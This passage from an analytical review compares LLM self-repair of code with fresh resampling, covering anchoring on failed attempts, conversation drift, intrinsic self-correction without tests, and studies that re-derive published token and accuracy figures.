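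The first two rounds produced 76% to 95% of each model's total gain. Every model improved, even the smallest, and Arimbur presents this as an update to the 2023 finding that self-repair often fails to help weaker models. But here Arimbur compares repair with a single attempt, which even a poor repairer would beat, while the 2023 study compared it with the same number of fresh programs.

A large gain can also mean the first attempt failed for an avoidable reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest gain on HumanEval, 17.1 points, partly because its reasoning text sometimes got mixed into its code, so the software could not extract the program. Qwen3 showed the same effect. With its reasoning mode on, it gained 14.0 points from repair and finished at 89.0%. With the mode off, it gained only 4.9 points but finished higher, at 92.7%.

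### Which errors are easiest to repair?

Repair rates depended on the type of error. On HumanEval, the models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which the program uses a variable or function it never defined. They repaired about 66% of syntax errors, which are invalid Python, and about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program runs but returns a wrong answer, like the median function that returned 3 instead of 2.5. The error message for a name error includes the undefined name, but a wrong answer gives little indication of which line caused it. On MBPP, which has shorter problems, the models repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

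Arimbur suggests repairing errors that have clear messages and generating a new program after assertion errors, which were the most common type for every model. This is plausible, but the study compared repair rates across error types and did not measure how often a new program succeeds after each type. Regeneration may also do well on the errors that are easiest to repair, since an undefined name, for example, is often a slip that a second attempt would avoid.

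The wording of the repair prompt mattered too. A separate test with two rounds of repair compared a prompt that only gave the error and asked for a corrected function with one that asked the model to work out what the error meant, find its cause and decide on a fix before writing any code. Llama 3.3 70B gained 6.7 points with the first prompt and 12.2 with the second, Qwen3 gained 3.7 and 7.3, and Llama 3.1 8B gained 9.8 and 11.6. Some of the difference is probably noise, because the 70B model's first-attempt score varied between 81.1% and 84.1% across these runs even though the request was the same. The results still fit the older evidence that models' ability to repair code is limited by how well they diagnose the error.

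### Does repair really use fewer tokens?

Arimbur also compared repair with blind resampling for four of the models on HumanEval, allowing five attempts either way. Resampling solved more problems for Llama 3.1 8B, repair solved more for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout, and the two tied for Qwen3. Arimbur concludes that self-repair "is always more token-efficient", with savings of 11% to 54%.

The token totals do not support this conclusion, because repair stopped at the first success, while the totals for resampling appear to include all five samples for every problem. That would be 820 samples per model, at an average of 267 to 311 tokens each.

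The paper does not state this directly, but its other figures are hard to explain otherwise. If resampling had stopped at the first success, Qwen3 would have needed only about 230 samples, and the 223,000 tokens it used would average over 950 per sample. At that rate, the 164 first attempts alone would have used more than 150,000 tokens, but the whole repair run, including those first attempts, used 102,000.

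The comparison is fairer if both strategies stop at the first success. The last column of the table estimates what resampling would then use. This estimate is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the paper.

| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Tokens for repair | Tokens for resampling, as published | Tokens for resampling with early stopping (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
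| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 | 85,000–93,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 | 67,000–72,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 | 85,000–93,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 | 60,000–63,000 |

With early stopping, a second sample is necessary only if the first fails, a third only if the first two fail, and so on. The average number of samples per problem is therefore

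1 + (1 − pass@1) + (1 − pass@2) + (1 − pass@3) + (1 − pass@4)

The paper gives pass@5 but not the other values, so the estimate uses the first-attempt score from the repair run as pass@1 and sets limits on the values in between. The token figure is lowest if the second sample already brings coverage up to pass@5, and highest if coverage rises in a straight line from pass@1 to pass@5. Coverage cannot rise more slowly than that at first, because each extra sample adds no more than the one before. For Llama 3.3 70B, these limits give between 1.44 and 1.56 samples per problem.

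On these assumptions, resampling uses between 35% and 57% fewer tokens than repair. The weakest assumption concerns pass@1. The first attempts in the repair run used temperature 0, while resampling used 0.8, where the average program may be worse. Even if pass@1 were ten points lower for every model, resampling would still use fewer tokens in all four cases, at most about 106,000.

The paper attributes the supposed saving to repair generating only the corrected function, while resampling generates a complete solution. But in HumanEval the complete solution is usually a single function, and a repair prompt also has to include the failed code and the error message. Subtracting the first attempts' tokens from the totals leaves roughly 850 to 1,000 tokens per repair, about three times as many as for a fresh sample.

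The difference in cost would be smaller, because both strategies would make about the same number of calls to the model and the extra tokens in a repair are mostly input, which providers usually sell for less than output. Still, the figures give no evidence that repair is cheaper. In Verma's experiment with small models, where both strategies stopped at the first success, resampling generated the fewest tokens at all three model sizes.

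Repair's lead in accuracy, four problems for Llama 3.3 70B and six for Scout, is also less certain than it looks. If resampling with the 70B model had stopped early, the tokens left over from repair's budget would have allowed about nine more attempts at each of the 15 problems it had not solved, and some of those might have succeeded. The two strategies also ran at different temperatures, which makes the result harder to interpret. Arimbur acknowledges that a proper test would run repair at a higher temperature too, so that the strategies differed only in the error message.

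### How many rounds are worth running?

In July 2026, Kiecker and colleagues published a study of how long repair loops should run. They tested six tools that generate code, write tests or translate programs from one language to another. Each tool ran with three inexpensive models, Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and allowed up to ten repairs. Most of the gain came from the first three or four repairs, and there was almost none after the fifth to seventh. How quickly the gains shrank depended more on the tool than on the model. In the translation tool, the first repair increased the number of completed tasks by an average of 32% and the second by 1.5%, while in a simple chat loop for writing tests, the fourth repair still added 13%.

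The gain from a first repair can be misleading, as two versions of one code generator show. One version included the tests in its original prompt, and its first repair increased the number of completed tasks by 4.6%. The other withheld the tests until the first repair, which increased the number by 871%. After the early rounds, the two versions followed similar curves. Most of the 871% gain came from adding the tests, which could have gone into the first prompt.

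The study had no resampling arm, so it can show when repairs stop helping but not whether fresh attempts would have helped more. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) offers some evidence that fresh attempts can help more. It estimates how quickly a model's debugging loses effectiveness and discards the failed attempts at a calculated point in the loop. All six models tested improved. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.8%, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. These gains support mixing the two strategies, as the REx algorithm does, but they do not show how resampling alone would have performed.

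On larger tasks, three rounds may be too few. For *A Benchmark for Language Models in Real-World System Building*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 268 open-source software packages that built successfully for one type of processor but not for another. A model could edit the files, receive a log of the next build attempt and continue from its partly repaired version. Of the 163 packages being moved in one direction between the two processor types, GPT-5 fixed 60 in the first round, 19 in the second and 24 in the third. Its success rate on the packages still broken rose from 18% in the second round to 29% in the third.

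This is the opposite of the usual decline. A likely explanation is that a build often stops at its first serious error, so fixing one problem reveals the next. Each new log then contains new information, whereas a short function that keeps failing the same test produces much the same message every time.

More rounds help only if the model uses the new information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 16 of the same 163 packages in its first round and none afterwards. According to the logs, it typically rechecked its earlier edits in the later rounds without changing anything. Jin and colleagues ran all the models with extended reasoning turned off, which may have held some of them back. This study didn't compare repair with resampling either.

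### Harder problems and newer models

Few studies compare repair and regeneration at equal budgets using models from 2026, and even fewer do so on whole repositories. The available results suggest that feedback quality matters more as tasks get harder.

Gu and colleagues tested this on 167 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. When the repair prompt included errors from only the few public tests, independent sampling did better for the same number of programs. One reason is that the repair loop had to stop once a program passed the public tests, even if it would fail the hidden tests used for grading. When the model could also see errors from the hidden tests, repair matched independent sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, but not for a DeepSeek model with 7 billion. Few users could give a model such complete feedback, so this result shows roughly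 how well repair can do under favourable conditions.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for newer models. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as compiling software or recovering a damaged database. They compared five independent runs per task with five runs of what they called sequential refinement, in which a summarising agent examined each run and its test result, and the next run received the summary.

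With test results available, the three models solved an average of 87.1% of the tasks in at least one run using refinement, against 82.0% using independent runs. Refinement's lead was 5.6 points for Opus 4.6, 6.2 for GPT-5.4 and 3.5 for GPT-5.4 mini. When Wang and colleagues doubled the budget to ten runs for Opus 4.6, refinement still led, 93.1% to 88.7%.

Without test results, refinement fell behind independent runs. Refinement had to return its last run and averaged 69.3%, while independent runs averaged 72.3% when the model chose among its own five results.

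This is a modest advantage for learning from failure, and it may be smaller than it looks. The researchers matched the number of runs but not the tokens, so the comparison ignores the extra tokens refinement used for summaries. The 5.6-point difference is also only about five of the 89 tasks.

This result doesn't quite favor repair either, because every run started in a new, clean environment. The agent received an account of the failed attempt but did not continue from its files. In that respect, the method is closer to regenerating with an improved prompt than to fixing the previous output.

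Wang and colleagues also tried having a model rewrite the agent's instructions and tools after each run, then starting the agent again. With test results, this solved an average of 85.6% of the tasks, close to refinement. One database task shows why this can help. In a failed run, the agent opened the database before backing it up, and opening it deleted the damaged file the agent was supposed to recover. The revised instructions told it to back up the files first, and the next run succeeded. An independent run would not have had this warning and could easily have made the same mistake.

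*SWE-sweep* (2026) provides a rare direct comparison for work on a whole repository. Its agents have to find and fix bugs by themselves. On the five repositories with the most bugs, the paper compared ten agents run in sequence, each starting from the previous agent's patch, with ten independent agents that all started from the original code. With the model Luna at a high reasoning setting, the first agent in the sequence fixed 1.6% of the bugs, and the patch had fixed 3.5% after all ten. The ten independent agents together fixed 4.1%.

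The independent agents' figure counts a bug as fixed if any one of them fixed it. Getting all those fixes would require combining ten separate patches, which may conflict, whereas the sequence produces a single patch. However, *SWE-sweep* reports 42 runs across four models in which a later change in the sequence undid at least one earlier fix.

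## Why can seeing its failed attempt hold a model back?

Anchoring can waste much of a repair loop's budget, because a retry that copies the failed program fails again.

A little algebra shows how much. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability p. A retry with the failed program in its prompt reproduces that program with probability c. Otherwise it produces something different, which succeeds with probability q. The retry's overall chance of success is (1 − c)q, so it beats a fresh attempt only if

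q > p/(1 − c)

If a fresh attempt succeeds 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and 60% of retries repeat the failed program (c = 0.6), the retries that change something must succeed 75% of the time to match fresh attempts. If seeing the failed program didn't help and those retries still succeeded only 30% of the time (q = 0.3), the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be 58%, compared with 83% for five fresh attempts. Whether self-repair beats fresh attempts therefore depends on how often the model repeats itself and how much the error message improves the other retries.

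### A placebo for the error message

Most self-repair prompts contain both the failed program and the error message, which makes it hard to tell what each contributes. Verma separated their effects by comparing four retry prompts. The first was blind resampling. The second added the failed program and a bare notice that it was incorrect. The third replaced the notice with real test output: an input that failed, the expected result and the actual result. The fourth also told the model to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

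The bare notice serves as a placebo. The model still rereads and corrects its program, but without information about what went wrong. Comparing the second prompt with the third shows the effect of the test output, and comparing the first with the second shows the effect of seeing the failed program.

Verma tested all four prompts on 378 short Python tasks with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt started from the same first attempts and allowed up to eight retries. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

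| Added to the retry prompt | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (First attempt only) | 56.6 | 59.8 | 70.9 |
| Nothing | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Failed program and bare notice | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Failed program and test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Failed program, test output and written reflection | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

For the smallest model, all three prompts that included the failed program ended 6.1 points below blind resampling. Adding the test output to the bare notice raised the score by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points at the three model sizes, none statistically distinguishable from zero. At 7 billion parameters, the four prompts were effectively tied.

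Verma also measured how much of its text each retry shared with the previous attempt. Under blind resampling, between 2% and 14% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with between 33% and 68% when the prompt included the failed program. This is strong evidence of copying, but not all copying is harmful. A good repair may also be nearly identical to the program it fixes, as when it corrects one comparison sign in a long function. Tasks that the model never solves also count more heavily in these percentages, because each contributes eight retries, while a task solved on the first retry contributes one. The similarity matters because success rates fell as similarity rose.

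The evidence that a failed program alone does harm is stronger than the evidence that test output adds nothing. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports a similar experiment with three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, limited to 290 cases in which eight earlier samples had all failed. Blind resampling solved 26 cases, while retries that showed the model only the failed program solved 8. Retries solved 26 when facts from the test run were added to the failed program, but only 11 when uninformative bullet points in the same format were added instead. The facts therefore undid the damage from the failed code but gave no advantage over blind resampling. Even this result is fragile, because the bullet points did better than the facts in a small separate sample.

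### Why the penalty shrinks in better models

Verma's main experiment used compressed versions of the models, which might handle long prompts badly, but the loss at 1.5 billion parameters was about the same with full-precision weights. Two models from another family, DeepSeek-Coder, also did worse after seeing the failed program. Across the six configurations, the loss correlated closely (0.96) with the share of tasks solved at the first attempt. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed programs are more often nearly right, so staying close to them does less harm.

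Part of this correlation arises because only failed tasks get a retry, so a model with fewer failures has less to lose. The last column of the table corrects for this by dividing the loss by the share of tasks the model retried. These figures are calculated from Verma's results.

| Model | Solved at first attempt | Loss with bare notice, in points | Loss as a share of retried tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
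| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, full precision | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, compressed | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7% |

After this correction, the four smallest configurations have similar penalties even though their first-attempt scores range from 20% to 60%. Only the two largest models do clearly better. These results still fit Verma's explanation. But there are only six configurations, two of them versions of the same model, which is too few to show whether size or first-attempt quality matters more. The experiment also covers only small models writing short functions.

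Another possible explanation is that small models do worse with any extra text. Verma tested this by putting working solutions to two other tasks in the prompt and found no measurable effect. But in Aphale and Singh's robot experiments, repeating rules that were already in the prompt lowered the recovery rate from 68.3% to 61.1%. Both anchoring and distraction may therefore hold small models back.

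### Three explanations for the advantage of independent attempts

Gu and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied larger models that reason at length before answering. They used 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, whose answers are whole numbers, and the 167 LiveCodeBench programming problems. In the sequential runs, a model made up to eight attempts, with either its last answer or all its earlier answers in the prompt. The simplest version of the prompt ended with "Please re-answer." The researchers tested three possible reasons why independent attempts did better.

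The first was selection, since independent attempts went through a vote or best-of-n while a sequence returned its last answer. In mathematics, applying the same vote to the sequential answers brought no gain. In programming, choosing the best program from each sequence narrowed the gap, partly because some sequences had broken a correct early program. But the gap grew when the hidden tests were used to choose, which suggests that the independent attempts contained more correct programs.

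The second possible explanation was prompt length. Showing only the last answer typically added one or two thousand tokens, and those sequences still did worse. The researchers also put unrelated code files in front of the programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% of the problems per attempt without these files and 63.2% with about 32,000 tokens of them. With eight attempts and selection by the hidden tests, it solved 77.8% in both cases.

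The third was reduced exploration, and the evidence for it was much stronger. The researchers converted each solution into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how closely the lists matched, with 1 as the maximum. By one such measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash's programs had an average similarity of 0.88 when it wrote them independently and 0.96 when it saw its last attempt. Similarity rose for every model tested, in both mathematics and programming. Some of this increase is harmless, because a model that keeps a correct answer also produces similar solutions.

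The models also reasoned less on later attempts. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning fell below 2,000 tokens on average when the prompt included all its earlier programs, although nothing limited its length. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B wrongly assumed that sums of three cubes are spread evenly across the possible remainders. Its seventh attempt answered 147 instead of 735, and its eighth repeated the argument and answer almost word for word. Test results did not always prevent this repetition. Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted the same program as its fifth, seventh and eighth attempts at one problem, even though it kept receiving the same failed test.

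Induction heads may explain the loss of variety. These components find an earlier passage that resembles the current text and make the model more likely to repeat what came next in that passage. Gu and colleagues saw the typical attention pattern of these heads in Qwen3-14B, whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. This makes copying a plausible explanation, but attention maps from individual problems cannot show that the heads cause the loss of variety.

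When Gemini 2.5 Flash made just one more attempt, having earlier solutions in the prompt improved its accuracy. The clean prompt did better only when the model made several attempts from each prompt and the tests picked the best. Earlier work can thus improve the average attempt while making the attempts more alike. Someone who can make only one more attempt may do well to show the model its earlier work, but someone who can make eight should usually start most of them from a clean prompt.

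### Getting lost in conversation

Anchoring can also begin before anyone has noticed a failure. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. One instruction is to work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be until the boy is ready for a snowball fight, and gives the numbers in later messages.

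Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were on average 39% lower when the model received an instruction in pieces over several messages than when it received the whole instruction at once. Models kept about 95% of their original score when they got all the pieces in a single message, so the splitting alone doesn't explain the drop. The models' best runs were 16% worse, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer before they had all the facts, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on those early answers even after new information contradicted them.

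Newer models still have this problem, though less severely. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that Laban's team repeated the test with models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%. Some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured losses of 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.164 for Grok 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.193 for the older GPT-4o. Access to documents doesn't remove the loss. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested question answering with a search step, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest but still lost an average of 5.4 points out of 100.

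Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own earlier replies. They replaced each reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, which recovers only about a seventh of the average loss. The rest must have other causes, unless the replaced replies also contained useful work. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose one such cause, a mismatch between what users mean and how models interpret them.

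Some of the replaced replies contained useful work. Replacing them raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that call software functions but lowered scores by 0.133 on programming tasks. On tasks with a pass-or-fail result, the replacement turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. Clearing the history of every conversation therefore makes some results worse.

Similar carry-over happens in conversations with real users. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used a second model to check 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in real conversations. The second model judged that 14% of them repeated an error or followed an outdated assumption from an earlier reply. In one example, a user asked for code using UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code,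 which introduced a bug. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and retested 96 of the flagged replies, none of the problems came back. Some might have disappeared on any second try, but it is hard to explain by chance why all 96 did.

### Ways to reduce anchoring

In Verma's experiment, written reflection reduced nearly identical retries by roughly a third, but it never clearly beat blind resampling and used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many generated tokens. Aphale and Singh had the model write a critique, then showed it only the critique and not the failed program. This recovered 56.0% of failures, compared with 70.6% for blind resampling in the same evaluation. A wrong diagnosis can apparently mislead a model even when it can't see the code. Asking for more self-criticism doesn't solve this. In Gu and colleagues' mathematics tests, "Please re-answer"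 worked better than asking the model to find and fix problems in its answer.

Showing a model only its last attempt takes a shorter prompt than showing all of them and works slightly better. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept improving over more attempts when it saw only its last program, but its results stayed flat when it saw the full history. Its programs were still almost as similar to each other as they were with the full history, so most of the anchoring remained.

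Restating the requirements helps more in a new conversation than in the old one. When Laban and colleagues added a final message that restated every requirement, GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6. It scored 90.9 when given the same list in a new conversation, so the old conversation was still holding it back by about 14 points. According to The Decoder, the researchers advise asking the model to summarise all the requests so far and starting a new chat from that summary.

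Short summaries also work in ordinary conversations. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary, a judge model often rated the new replies as good as, or better than, those written with the full history. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse, because many follow-up questions depend on something said earlier.

However, a summary can preserve the mistake. In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) studied "attractors", groups of similar answers that a model rarely leaves once it reaches them. They tested three sequential methods with three open models on mathematics and game problems, and on average 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within the first four rounds. One of the methods, Reasoning Cache, summarises each answer and writes the next one from the summary. Between 23% and 73%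 of its runs entered an attractor that early, depending on the model and the problems. A summary that keeps the requirements and the observed failure but leaves out the attempted solution should be less risky.

Getting stuck on an answer is only bad if the answer is wrong. By comparing pairs of runs on the same problem, Rance and colleagues estimated that escaping wrong answers that models get stuck on would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points. To help models escape, they picked one of several models at random for each step, since one model may not get stuck on the same answer as another. This reduced early sticking by 21.2 points on average and gave 3.3 points more coverage than the same number of independent attempts.

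Even weaker models helped in this role, but they could also lead the run away from a correct answer. To improve final accuracy as well, the researchers had to balance mixing models with using the strongest one alone, which raised accuracy by 2.2 points on olympiad problems. They did not test frontier models, so it is unclear how much mixing those would help.

Developers can also fix this problem through training, at least in smaller models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters to respond to information given gradually over a conversation as they would if they received it all at once. The models reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This doesn't help someone using an existing model, but it suggests that the loss comes from behavior that training can change.

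### When the error message is worth the anchoring

The best argument for self-repair is that an error message contains information that a fresh attempt lacks. Suppose a hidden test requires the median function to return None for an empty list, but the request doesn't mention this. A fresh attempt might crash, return 0 or raise an error, because the model can only guess the required behaviour. An error message that includes the expected value, None, removes the need to guess. If only 5% of fresh attempts succeed, repair succeeds more often even when the model copies its failed program in 60% of retries, provided that more than 12.5% of the other retries succeed.

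Stronger models may also make better use of this information. Verma's trend suggests that the penalty disappears not far above 7 billion parameters. In both *How Many Tries Does It Take?* and Gu and colleagues' runs with hidden-test errors, repair did better relative to resampling with the larger models than with the smallest. None of these results shows a large advantage for repair, but they suggest that findings from 1.5-billion-parameter models may not hold for current ones.

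The information can often be kept without the failed code, as in the refinement runs on Terminal-Bench. In the example, the user can add the rule about empty lists to the original request and generate the function again.

Discarding the code also discards whatever was right about it. Very little is lost when the code is a three-line function. But in a long program with one fault, staying close to the earlier version protects the parts that already work, so the tendency that hurts a retry on a short task can be an advantage.

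## What happens when a model revises work without a reliable test?

When a model revises its work without a reliable test, it often changes correct outputs into incorrect ones. Newer models do this much less when they have clear requirements or when answers are easy to check.

### Noticing, locating and correcting a fault

To revise its work, a model has to notice that something is wrong, locate the fault and correct it. With the median function, this means noticing that it mishandles lists of even length, tracing the problem to the last line, and changing that line to average the two middle values. A failed test shows that something is wrong and often helps locate the fault. Without a test or any other outside feedback, the model has to do all three steps by itself. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, called this setting intrinsic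 self-correction.

"Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet" reports tests in which models answered a question, reviewed the answer for problems and then answered again. GPT-4 solved 95.5% of 200 grade-school mathematics problems at first, 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. In the same study's runs with an answer key, described earlier, GPT-4 instead rose from 191 to 195 correct answers. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, one review cut GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, so a request to review the answer may push the model towards one of them.

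The study also found that some earlier reports of successful self-correction relied on weak first prompts. In one constrained writing task, an earlier report had found that revision raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. When Huang and colleagues wrote a better first prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered it to 75.1. They also tested a debate in which several copies of a GPT-3.5 model criticised one another's solutions. With nine responses per problem, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, while a majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

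In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured separately how often three older models noticed their wrong answers and how often they corrected them, using 500 of the more complex grade-school problems. GPT-3.5 noticed 82% of its wrong answers and corrected 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku noticed 10% and corrected 29%. A model can correct an answer without noticing a mistake because a request to check the solution may lead it to solve the problem again. The figures for noticing are hard to interpret because Li tested only wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%.

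Models seem to be particularly weak at locating their errors. Li asked each model where its error was and then gave it that location as a hint. The share of errors corrected fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude 3 Haiku, probably because many of the hints were wrong. Li concludes that the hints hurt all three models, but the third, DeepSeek, went from five corrections to eight out of 30. Accurate hints can help. Tyen and colleagues, cited in *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), found that models often failed to locate errors that they could correct once someone showed them where the errors were.

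Models also miss errors in their own text more often than errors from elsewhere. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) credits this finding to Tsui, who called it the self-correction blind spot. Adding the word "Wait" led models to make corrections they had otherwise missed, so part of the problem is that they don't use an ability they have.

### Training a model to revise

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to train a model to correct its own mistakes. Before this training, the model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, fell from 52.6% to 41.4% accuracy on competition mathematics when a second prompt asked it to correct any error in its solution. It corrected about 10% of its wrong answers but changed 30% of its right answers to wrong ones.

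Training models on examples of successful corrections helped very little. The models learned to make small changes or none, and one version didn't fix or break a single answer. This is probably because a model can do well on the training problems by giving its best answer first and then leaving it alone. The examples also contained the original model's mistakes, which differed from the ones the model made after training.

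Their own method, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on its own attempts. In the first stage, the researchers reward a correct second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to what the original model would write. This stops the model from producing the same answer twice. In the second stage, they reward both attempts, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a heavy penalty for the reverse.

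After this training, the model solved 60.0% of the problems on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. Revision now raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points, whereas before the training it had lowered accuracy by 11.2. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from breaking fewer correct answers. The share of correct answers that revision broke fell from 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose only from about 10% to 14.5%.

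SCoRe also made it worthwhile to combine independent sampling with revision. With 32 solutions per problem, a vote among independent answers improved accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating 16 answers and revising each once improved it by 10.5 points.

### What newer models can do without feedback

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, June 2026) reports tests of newer models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and Mistral. The table gives some of the results. Its last two columns show the repair rate and the damage rate, calculated from the published figures.

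| Task and model | Correct at first | Correct after revision | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| Logic formulas, Mistral Large | 34.6% | 65.0% | 50% | 6% |
| Multiple-choice reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Open-ended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Expert-level questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

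The logic task is to find a set of true and false values that makes a long formula true. A solution is hard to find but easy to check, because the model can put the values into the formula and look at each part. This gives the model something close to a real test. Expert-level questions in chemistry or history have no such check, and on those even Gemini 2.5 Pro changed more than a quarter of its correct answers to wrong ones. Stav and colleagues found larger gains on the kinds of reasoning puzzle where answers were easier to verify.

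When revising its answers to the open-ended puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro rarely changed a correct answer to a wrong one, but it gained only 1.4 points. Strong models may already correct themselves while reasoning toward a first answer, which would leave less for a separate revision to fix. In a word game where players give one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

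These results are better than those from 2023, but the study compares revision, which took one or two extra calls to the model, with a single attempt. On the logic task, a user could have used those extra calls for new attempts and kept any that satisfied the formula.

### Repeated bug-fixing with no tests

A tool that keeps looking for bugs until it finds none gives the model many chances to break a program. Wang-Lin and colleagues studied such a loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B. They took 20 competitive programming problems and 40 C++ programs that people had submitted for each, some correct and some incorrect. They checked every version against hidden tests but never showed the models the results.

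In each round, the model saw only the current program, not the earlier versions or the problem the program was meant to solve. It then either rewrote the whole program or made a single search-and-replace edit. For edits, the prompt asked the model to fix only the most important bug and let it answer that there was none. The table gives the rates per round at temperature 0 for loops that began with correct programs.

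| Model | Type of edit | Repair rate | Damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Search and replace | 6.2% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Whole program | 4.0% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Search and replace | 4.1% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Whole program | 1.6% | 9.9% |

Damage was more common than repair in all four cases. Among loops that began with faulty programs at the same temperature, Gemini did slightly better when it rewrote the whole program, with a repair rate of 10.1% and a damage rate of 7.3%.

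In the third row, the repair rate r is 0.041 and the damage rate d is 0.424, so the projected long-run share of correct programs, r/(r + d), is about 9%. Starting from 100%, the share would fall to 58% after one round, 35% after two and 13% after five. The formula assumes constant rates, but a program that the model accepts as bug-free at temperature 0 never changes again, so the real share could settle higher.

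Small edits did more damage than whole rewrites. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model rewriting the whole program can keep its logic consistent, while a small edit may need further edits elsewhere to work. They also suspect that a model often compares code with one particular solution and treats other correct solutions as faulty.

Many of the loops never settled on a final version. In one case, Gemini removed a "+ 1" from a calculation of text length, then put it back in the next round. Both times, its explanation supported the opposite edit. At temperature 0, a model that isn't given the earlier versions will repeat such a pair of edits forever. These cycles were longer and more common with small edits. Some alternated between a correct program and a faulty one, so the result depended on when the loop stopped. A tool can easily save every version and stop when one recurs, as the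 researchers did.

### An internal signal for the urge to edit

The researchers also found a pattern inside Qwen that influences how readily it edits. They asked it whether each program contained a bug and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally. They took the average activations for programs it confidently labelled buggy and subtracted the average for programs it confidently labelled correct. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and adding or subtracting it while the model works changes its behaviour.

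Subtracting the direction stopped the bug-fixing loop. All the correct programs stayed correct, but none of the faulty ones were fixed. At a stronger setting, Qwen accepted a program that printed "Hello, Word!", a typo it normally caught. Adding the direction made it report a bug in a program that correctly printed "Hello, World!". It also made the model try to replace code that wasn't in the file.

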